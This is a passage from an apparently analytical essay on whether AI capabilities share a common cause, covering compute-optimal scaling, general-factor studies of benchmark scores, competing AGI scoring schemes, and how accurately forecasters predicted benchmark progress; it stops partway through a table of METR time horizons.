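The first seven systems use the same method, in which a transformer learns to predict tokens from a large collection of recordings or text. Cicero used this method for its messages but not for all of its planning.

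AlphaTensor, DeepNash, DreamerV3, Swift and the tokamak controller learned by reinforcement learning, each with its own game or simulator and its own reward. DeepNash's progress at Stratego did not help Swift race drones. AlphaTensor contains a transformer, as language models do, but it learned from its own games, so two systems can share a network design without sharing a method. Like a language model, GraphCast feeds each prediction back in to make the next, but it learned only from weather records.

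All 16 are neural networks, and faster chips and better software probably helped them all. But the amount of computation did not determine how well the specialists performed. Swift needed only a single workstation, and Ataraxos, trained with far less computation than DeepNash, beat a stronger Stratego player than DeepNash had faced.

Reusing a pretrained model in another field links the gains more directly, because improving the model can also improve the system built on it. Voyager used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, and AlphaCode 2 was built on Gemini. By 2025 such reuse was standard in robotics and had spread to the search for algorithms, so gains in different fields probably have more of a common cause now than they did in 2022.

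### Chinchilla and the effect of scale

Within language, the clearest common cause is scale, meaning more weights, more text and more computation. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) reports that the computation used to train language models grew tenfold about every five years before the transformer appeared in 2017, and tenfold every 1.2 years afterwards.

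A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between a bigger model and more text, because

computation ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. To find the best division, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind. They fitted the results with

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

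The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. E is the part that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The next term shrinks as the model grows, and the last one shrinks as the model is trained on more text. With a fixed amount of training compute, reducing one of these terms increases the other, so the best model balances them.

An earlier study had recommended using most of any extra computation to train larger models. A developer with ten times the computation was supposed to use 5.5 times as many weights and 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow about equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed the difference partly to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The earlier study had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, whatever its length.

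DeepMind tested the prediction with a new model, Chinchilla. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same amount of computation to train 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, over seven points more than Gopher, and beat Gopher on a wide range of other tests. It also beat a model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion weights.

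This is good evidence for a common cause, because DeepMind mainly changed the balance between model size and the amount of training text, and scores rose on many tasks that nobody had trained the model for individually. It also shows that the number of weights is a poor measure of scale by itself. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per weight and Gopher on about one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that some developers now deliberately go far beyond 20. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a smaller model trained on more text takes less compute to run.

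Even in language, the gains had causes other than scale. Training on human preferences led a small InstructGPT model to produce outputs that people preferred to those of the far larger GPT-3, and chain-of-thought prompting improved PaLM's results without further training.

### Looking for a common factor in test scores

If many abilities share one cause, models that do well on one benchmark should do well on others. Researchers can check this only for language models, because only they have been tested on enough of the same benchmarks. GraphCast and Swift, for example, can't answer law exam questions or write code, so the studies below don't apply to weather models, robots or game specialists.

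The idea comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general ability to explain the pattern. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Among people, the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50.

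Researchers often use principal component analysis to summarise many correlations at once. They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale every column to the same average and spread so that no benchmark counts for more than another. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If all the scores rise together, its weights are all positive and similar, so it is close to a simple average. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation without correlating with the first, and so on until no variation is left.

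When the first component accounts for much of the variation, researchers call it a general factor. Its share depends on the number of benchmarks as well as on how closely they agree. If K benchmarks all have the same positive correlation r with one another, then

share of the first component = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If five benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.8, the first principal component explains 84% of the variance in scores. If the correlations are 0, it still explains 20%, because each of the five components explains an equal share. This minimum depends on the number of benchmarks, so shares from studies with different numbers of benchmarks are not directly comparable.

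### One factor or several

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, taken from a public website. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. The paper used factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis that separates what tests share from what is particular to each, and found that one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation.

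Nine of the 12 tests came from the same benchmark, MMLU, so some of the agreement may come from their shared format. The sample also included fine-tuned and merged versions of other models, which makes it less varied than 591 separately developed models would be. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general one, but that analysis gave impossible results. After exploring the data, they settled on the general factor and one weaker factor for reading and knowledge.

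Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, reached a different answer with 29 models and 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting raw text) and reasoning. Together these accounted for 82% of the variation. Models fine-tuned to follow requests (instruction tuning) tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting raw text. InstructGPT's training similarly made it worse at some tasks.

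The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found correlated with each other at 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could still lie behind them. Their study also included tests of raw text prediction, which the larger study did not, and an analysis can't reveal an ability that no test measures. Their three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly, as they had expected with so few language models, so the exact number of factors is uncertain.

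Newer benchmarks also tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation seems only slightly higher for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, than for pairs from different categories, with medians of 0.79 and 0.68, although Epoch AI's account swaps these figures at one point. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first principal component captures about half the variation in the scores behind its capabilities index. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated them from similar models, which may have made the scores look more consistent than they are.

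### How the release date can create a correlation

High correlations between scores do not prove that a single ability underlies them. If a company releases three models in successive years and works separately on two unrelated skills, scores on both could rise with each release and so correlate.

| Model | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20 | 25 |
| Year 2 | 50 | 45 |
| Year 3 | 80 | 85 |

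Work on one skill did not improve the other. Their scores have a correlation of 0.98, and the first principal component would account for 99% of the variation, but only because later models are better at both skills.

Real benchmark scores have this problem too. Krakauer (2026) found in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that release date alone accounts for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on each of five benchmarks. When Krakauer removed the straight-line trend over time from each benchmark, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, and every correlation stayed positive. Release date therefore inflates the general factor but doesn't account for all of it, at least among the 19 models studied.

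Model size has a similar effect. Kearns analysed 19 reasoning and language tasks and found an average rank correlation between tasks of 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after he allowed for the number of weights. Part of the apparent general ability is therefore due to size, which is still a common cause but a different one from general reasoning skill.

The result also depends on how researchers treat the scores. In a standard analysis, Kearns found one factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. When he allowed for scores to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off near the maximum, he instead found two factors of similar size, at 41% and 37%. Adding model size to this second analysis barely changed the split.

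### Whether the general factor is breaking up

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in early 2024 and has weakened as companies specialised. The evidence comes from four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval) and models from four periods:

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
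| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% compares eight models with four, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to test. When he shuffled the scores of the seven models from mid-2024, which removes any real relationship between the benchmarks, the first component still reached 64% in about one shuffle in twenty. Chance would produce such a figure even more often with only four models, so 64% is weak evidence of a real relationship.

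The smaller fall from 92% to 80% rests on more data, but it has other possible explanations. Krakauer argues that release dates can't be responsible because the models within each period are close in age, but the period with the 92% share covers 13 months, and MATH scores were rising by about 34 points a year. The following period covers only about six months, so progress over time had less time to raise the correlations. Scores on the older benchmarks were also approaching the maximum, where small differences between models are mostly noise.

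Krakauer also sees trade-offs between abilities, but the average correlation he cites is about what his method would produce without any. After he removed the first component from five benchmarks, the remaining scores had an average correlation of −0.24. Removing a component with nearly equal weights means that a model above its expected score on some benchmarks must be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −1/4. The correlations between individual pairs of benchmarks are more informative. MATH and the science benchmark GPQA still rose together, as did GSM8K and HumanEval, which suggests that some models are better at hard reasoning and others at routine procedures.

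### One ability, or separate investment in each

Epoch AI describes two situations that could produce the same correlations. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" one, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve. Developers work on all of them because customers want them all, so the scores rise together, as in the example with three models.

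The early history of language models supports the deep explanation. Models that had learned only to predict ordinary web text overtook specialised systems on one language task after another. Chinchilla's broad improvement over Gopher also fits this explanation, since DeepMind did not work on each task separately.

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis supports the contingent explanation. Models that score high on it tend to be good at multi-step computer tasks and relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on models that write code and carry out tasks, and this did not make them exceptional at advanced mathematics. The component was only borderline statistically significant, and the analysis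 predates the models of 2026.

Developers' spending is stronger evidence. They pay heavily for specialised training data, such as simulated workplaces where a model can practise one industry's tasks. If one general ability were enough, much of this spending would be unnecessary. But as Epoch AI acknowledges, practice in one industry may help in others, and spending figures alone wouldn't measure that.

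### How to tell them apart

Epoch AI proposes testing models on something unusual that was not in their training data. Scores on the new test should follow the general factor if one ability lies behind everything, but may not if each ability needs its own training. Outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Tests that the best models fail also get more attention, which could make exceptions to the general factor seem more common than they are.

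Some recent studies come close to this test by adapting tasks from psychology. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used three: completing a pattern of symbols or shapes, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 ordinary benchmarks. This favours the deep explanation, though with only ten models the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.5 to 0.97. The picture version of the pattern test was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09.

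*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 models with public weights. The scores shared two dimensions, and the main one was closely tied to scale. Few developers are likely to train models specifically for these tasks, so this result also suggests that scale brings some general improvement. However, larger models were not consistently more like people, and grouping the tasks by the human faculty they are meant to test, such as working memory, predicted new models' scores no better than grouping them at random.

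Neither study settles whether the gains share a cause. Psychologists have used some of these tests for decades, so descriptions of them are probably in the training data. The models also differ in age, size and maker, any of which could produce a correlation.

A developer could avoid those problems by giving one of two copies of a model extra training in a single skill, then comparing both on unrelated tasks. The nearest results so far come from game-playing agents. Gato's pretraining helped mainly with tasks similar to those it had already trained on, and SIMA 2 became worse at code, mathematics and science after training on games. Chinchilla improved at many tasks at once, but because it was trained on more text of every kind. A model seems to improve at more tasks when its training data is more varied, and practice at one kind of task mostly helps with similar tasks.

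## How to score breadth and generality

A reader needs a way to judge how broad a single system is. Researchers argued about this in 2023, when some claimed that GPT-4 was already an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

### The claim that GPT-4 was broad enough

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft reported their experiments with an early version of GPT-4 in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". They tested it on problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and psychology, judged its performance close to human level, and concluded that people could reasonably see it as an early, incomplete AGI. That October, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig went further in "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", arguing that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI and that in a few decades people would recognise them as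 its first true examples, despite their many flaws.

There is a serious argument for calling GPT-4 generally intelligent. Earlier programs mostly did the jobs their developers had trained them for, whereas users could ask GPT-4 for a contract, a sonnet, a Python script, or a mixture nobody had planned. People count as generally intelligent without being good at everything, so GPT-4's failures don't prove that it wasn't. If generality comes in degrees, GPT-4 had far more of it than any program before it.

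The evidence was less impressive than the argument. Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, classed the Microsoft report as a one-off manual analysis. Microsoft's researchers picked the problems themselves, and Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, dismissed the October essay as another premature announcement in a field that has made them since the 1960s.

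Brookings' *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence* compared several definitions of AGI in July 2023. All of them required a system to work across many domains, adapt to change and solve problems that were not in its training data. GPT-4 clearly met the first requirement. Its breadth was weaker evidence that it met the other two, because its training data covered so much that few exam questions were really new to it.

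Some academics still claim that AGI has already arrived. Johnson reported for the University of California San Diego that four academics there made this argument in a Comment for *Nature*.

### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, had explained why skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence in "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019). With enough training data or built-in knowledge, he argued, a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a known task. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form,

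intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + practice)

Suppose two programs with the same starting knowledge both learn to win 60% of their games at a new board game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20 million. A benchmark gives them the same score, but Chollet's measure ranks the first far higher. Chollet's measure would also give Gato little credit for its hundreds of tasks, since Gato was trained on expert play in all of them. Chollet's benchmark, ARC, uses puzzles that each have a different rule and only a few examples. ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, comes from the same line of work.

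This definition is hard to apply because its denominator, the amount of practice, is hard to measure. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's training data, so outsiders can't calculate how much relevant practice it had. The result also depends on whether pretraining counts as practice. A language model that learns a task from three examples in its prompt looks very efficient if pretraining is left out, but extremely inefficient if it is included. People have a similar head start from evolution, which nobody knows how to measure either.

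Someone who needs a contract translated has no reason to care how the system learned to translate. Chollet's measure is more useful for predicting how well a system will perform on tasks that no developer prepared it for. A report on breadth should therefore cover current skills and the speed of learning new ones separately.

### Whether any test can represent ability in general

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object to general benchmarks altogether. The title comes from a picture book in which a Sesame Street character visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots, a hall for tall things, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

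Raji and colleagues compare benchmarks for "language understanding" or "visual understanding" to that museum. The makers of GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, asked colleagues for ideas, received about 30, and dropped some for practical reasons such as licensing. In a 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the photographs came from the United States and about 1% from China. Yet when a Microsoft model passed the human score on SuperGLUE in 2021, the company called the result a milestone towards general AI. Raji and colleagues argue that adding more tasks wouldn't help, because any dataset is finite and reflects somebody's choices.

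Language models' benchmark scores are correlated, so results on one set of tests help to predict results on others. This is a better argument for judging generality from a finite set of tests than the comparison with polling. Pollsters can estimate the views of millions of people from a sample of a thousand, but they know roughly who is in the population, and nobody has a list of all mental tasks to sample from.

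Such predictions can still fail in a particular job. Saxon and colleagues cite Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a discount that did not exist. A court made the airline pay. No general benchmark would have predicted that mistake, but a test built from the airline's own rules could have caught it. Raji and colleagues also favour benchmarks for concrete tasks, and methods such as error analysis and adversarial testing. Their paper refutes the claim that a high score proves general ability, but it does not rule out using scores to support a more modest claim.

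### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, tried to replace the yes-or-no question with a grid. One side of Google DeepMind's grid records whether a system is narrow or general, and the other records how well it performs:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
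| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

To reach a level as a general system, an AI must meet that level's standard on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. Unlike in Chollet's approach, how it does them doesn't matter. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 as level 1, "Emerging AGI", in a table that the blog Zbigatron reproduces in simplified form. No general system had reached level 2, but they rated the Go program AlphaGo a narrow "Virtuoso". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) names ChatGPT 4.5 instead in its summary of the level 1 ratings, but that model did not exist in 2023.

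Under the grid, both sides of the 2023 dispute are partly right, since the chatbots count as AGI but only of the lowest grade. The grid's percentiles are less exact than they look. On the bar exam, GPT-4 scored higher than the median first-time candidate but lower than the median candidate who passed, so it was "Competent" at that task if "skilled adults" means first-time candidates, but not if it means those who passed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also calls the percentiles underspecified, and notes that there is no agreed procedure for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks.

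Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. They propose five grades of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. These grades would help distinguish a system competent at 51 of 100 tasks from one competent at 99, provided that people can agree on the list of tasks.

### Ten abilities and a total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and lists ten abilities to score. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistics on human mental tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, divided among narrower skills, and a score of 100 would mean AGI. Marcus, the critic of the 2023 claims, is a co-author of the paper.

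| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The scores for each ability are more informative than the total. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, and ten of those points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing. Neither model got any points for storing what it learns from experience, and GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 at retrieving knowledge, which includes avoiding invented facts. These scores are now out of date, since GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and much stronger models have followed.

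The scheme specifies tasks without fixing a set of questions, so assessors can use the best tests available and mark the answers by hand. This makes the scheme harder to train for, but two assessors may reach different totals. The scheme leaves out physical skills and doesn't try to predict economic value. A deeper worry is that the ten categories describe how people differ from one another, and language models may differ in other ways, as the *CogBattery* results suggest.

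### How the choice of average changes the result

Adding up the ten scores lets a strength make up for a weakness. Suppose one system scores 50 on each of two abilities and another scores 90 and 10. Both have an arithmetic mean of 50, but the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, is 50 for the first system and 30 for the second.

Which system is better depends on how people will use it. If they can limit it to the jobs it does well, the system with scores of 90 and 10 may be more valuable. If every job needs both abilities, and the scores are independent chances of success, the system with 50 and 50 finishes 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of jobs, and the one with 90 and 10 finishes 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. The geometric mean ranks them correctly in that case because it increases with the product of the scores.

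Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies this idea to the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 with a general formula for n abilities:

mean = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Setting p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and letting p approach 0 gives the geometric mean. At p = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still, and would be 18 for scores of 90 and 10. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1 and calls the outcome a measure of coherence. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (Fourati's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58, one point above the total in the table.)

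The low figures depend heavily on how the formula treats a score of zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other scores are, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny constant. With the scores in the table, replacing GPT-5's zero for memory storage with 1 point out of 100 gives a geometric mean of about 39, but a ten-thousandth of a point gives about 15, even though no memory test could distinguish those two replacement scores.

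Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. That is weak support, since percentages on two different scales need not match. The objection to simple addition is still sound, and the easiest way to address it is to report the lowest score next to the average.

### Comparing each ability with people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's newer scheme, which divides cognition into ten faculties and doesn't combine them into a total score. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of these.

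Testers first give the system several kinds of task for each faculty, using unpublished questions and an independent auditor. They then give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they plot the percentage of people that the system outperforms on each faculty, with a margin of uncertainty.

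Scoring above the human median on all ten faculties is a stricter standard than it may seem. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share is higher, but many ordinary people would fall below the median on at least one faculty.

The framework is still a plan. Its published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition lack good tests. Burnell and colleagues also want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, but if a system can search the web during a history quiz, the quiz no longer tests its memory.

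### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The schemes above need new tests or an assessor's judgement. Epoch AI's index uses benchmark scores that already exist, from 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI. Most models have taken only some of them, so a simple average would favour models that took the easy ones. The index instead estimates each model's capability, C, together with each benchmark's difficulty, D, and slope, α:

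expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4:

| Model's capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

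The estimates are possible because some models have taken more than one benchmark. Suppose model X took only an easy test, model Z took only a hard one, and model Y took both. Y's two scores help us estimate how much harder the hard test is, and so compare X with Z. A program searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together, and reports a range for each. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model at 150 is not "15% more capable" than one at 130.

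The index is useful for comparing models that never took the same test, but it measures their general level and not their breadth, so a balanced model and a lopsided one can get the same score. It also works poorly when people are included. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) reports that most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI puzzles and about as well as chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single scale therefore can't rank people and those models correctly on both tests.

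That analysis uses four scales instead. It ranks the leading models of August 2026 above every group of people on scientific knowledge, and probably above average people but below experts on abstract puzzles. However, only 6% of the possible scores are available, and in four of ten runs the program reached a different solution, in which the best models were still below the average person on the puzzles.

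### Why the units are not equal

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those on a thermometer, where each degree is, for most purposes, the same amount of extra heat. A pupil who scores 6 out of 10 in mathematics is probably better at it than one who scores 4, but isn't 50% better.

More elaborate statistics don't remove the problem, because the formula itself determines the size of the steps. In the Epoch Capabilities Index, replace C with K = e^C and D with L = e^D. The formula becomes

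expected score = K^α / (K^α + L^α)

Models at 130, 140 and 150 on the first scale are evenly spaced, but on the second each is about 22,000 times higher than the one before. Both scales rank the models identically and predict the same scores, so no benchmark result can show which spacing is "true". Other curves also fit the data about as well. Lewis cites Epoch AI's own comparison in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), where the S-shaped curve explained 86.4% of the variation and a straight line with cut-off ends explained 86.8%.

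Rankings stay the same under these changes of scale. If one system does at least as well as another on every ability, it ranks at least as high overall under any sensible weighting or average. GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability in the table of ten. Neither the system with scores of 50 and 50 nor the one with 90 and 10 matches or beats the other on both abilities, so which one ranks higher overall depends on the choice of average.

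Counting the abilities on which a system beats the median person is also safe, because stretching the scale doesn't change whether the system or the person scores higher. Epoch AI publishes curves that make an index value concrete by converting it back into a model's expected score on each benchmark.

### A procedure for reporting breadth

Someone reporting on a system's breadth can avoid most of these problems with six steps:

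1. Name the exact system, including its tools and the software around it, and state whether one set of weights did everything.
2. Choose the tasks before testing, explain the choice, and group close relatives so that 254 similar game levels don't count as 254 abilities.
3. Compare each group of tasks with a stated group of people who had the same instructions, time and tools, and give the uncertainty.
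4. Publish the whole profile. Mark untested abilities as untested, since a blank is not a zero.
5. Count the abilities above a stated threshold and give the lowest score. If an average is necessary, name the type and the weights.
6. Report separately how the system did on tasks that were new to it, and how many examples or attempts it needed.

For GPT-5, the fifth step might read, "At least 9 points out of 10 on three abilities, 6 or 7 on two, and 4 or fewer on five, with zero for storing long-term memories." This is longer than "57%", but a buyer can use it to see which jobs not to give the system.

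## What breadth says about pace and forecasts

When many fields advance within two years, people tend to expect similar progress in the next two. Some forecasters recorded their predictions before the advances of 2022 and 2023, so we can check how accurate they were.

### Forecasts for MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. They had to predict the best score on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the first results:

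| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Contest mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising pictures altered to fool the model | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters had given the MATH and MMLU results very low probabilities. The MATH score came from Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM with extra training on mathematical text. Forecasters had not expected a MATH score above 50% until 2025.

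Google published Minerva's result on the day the forecasts fell due. The best score until then was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the contest had closed one day earlier. But timing doesn't explain the whole error. Steinhardt had paid another group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a forecast, which gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed 50.3% by 2026.

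Some forecasters did much better the following year. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt's predictions from July 2022 were slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU, but both results were well within his expected range. Users of Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. Steinhardt was judging his own forecasts, and two benchmarks are too few to separate skill from luck.

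The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (generalists with strong forecasting records) made predictions and tried to persuade each other. The superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, then raised their forecasts after learning of Minerva. Models passed 55% a year early. The experts did better, perhaps partly because more of them had heard about Minerva in time.

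The institute scored the tournament's shorter-term questions in 2025. Superforecasters had given AI about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts about 9%, but AI won gold in July 2025.

Forecasters made these errors mostly by underestimating language models, but this doesn't show that they underestimate AI in general. AI systems' resistance to altered pictures improved more slowly than forecasters expected, which is consistent with the difficulty of repairing KataGo. An earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus found weak, inconclusive evidence that users expected too much progress.

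### How researchers' expectations moved

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, that is, when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Each respondent paired three probabilities with three dates. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. That year is therefore not the median of the dates people named.

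| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for December 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. About 10% of the invited researchers responded. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences and in the journal where AI Impacts looked for respondents. The answers also predate most of the models of 2025 and 2026.

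The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after moving only one year in the previous six. But the dates for 32 individual tasks, such as folding laundry, moved an average of one year earlier, and 11 of them moved later.

A faster pace shifts distant dates more than near ones, which explains part of the difference. In 2023, the date forecast a year earlier for AI to do every task was 37 years away, and the new forecast cut that wait by 13 years, or 35%. A 35% cut would bring a task seven years away forward by about two and a half years, which is still more than the average shift for individual tasks. So respondents seem to have become more optimistic about AI as a whole than about the particular tasks on the list.

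### How the wording changes the answer

In the latest survey, the forecast dates for machines doing every task and every occupation are 56 years apart, even though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The occupation question also comes after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may make full automation seem harder.

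The format of the question also affects the forecast. In 2023, half of the respondents received probabilities and supplied the number of years. Their combined answers put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away. The others received numbers of years and supplied the probabilities, and their combined answers put it 34 years away. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between surveys. The shift is still real, since both surveys combined the two formats, and even the 34-year estimate was shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years in 2022.

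Other surveys use an easier standard. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked when machines would beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Its dates can't be compared directly with those of AI Impacts because they are for different events.

### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

METR avoids asking for opinions by measuring a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes half the time. Researchers time people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit an S-shaped curve:

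chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With METR's typical β of 0.6, a model with a two-hour horizon has a 77% chance of success on a half-hour task and a 35% chance on a four-hour one. It has an 80% chance only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less, so the 50% horizon greatly overstates how long a job a user could safely leave to the model.

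The horizon is also an average over very uneven results. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Nearly all of METR's tasks come from software and AI research, so METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from existing data in other fields:

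| Domain | Horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
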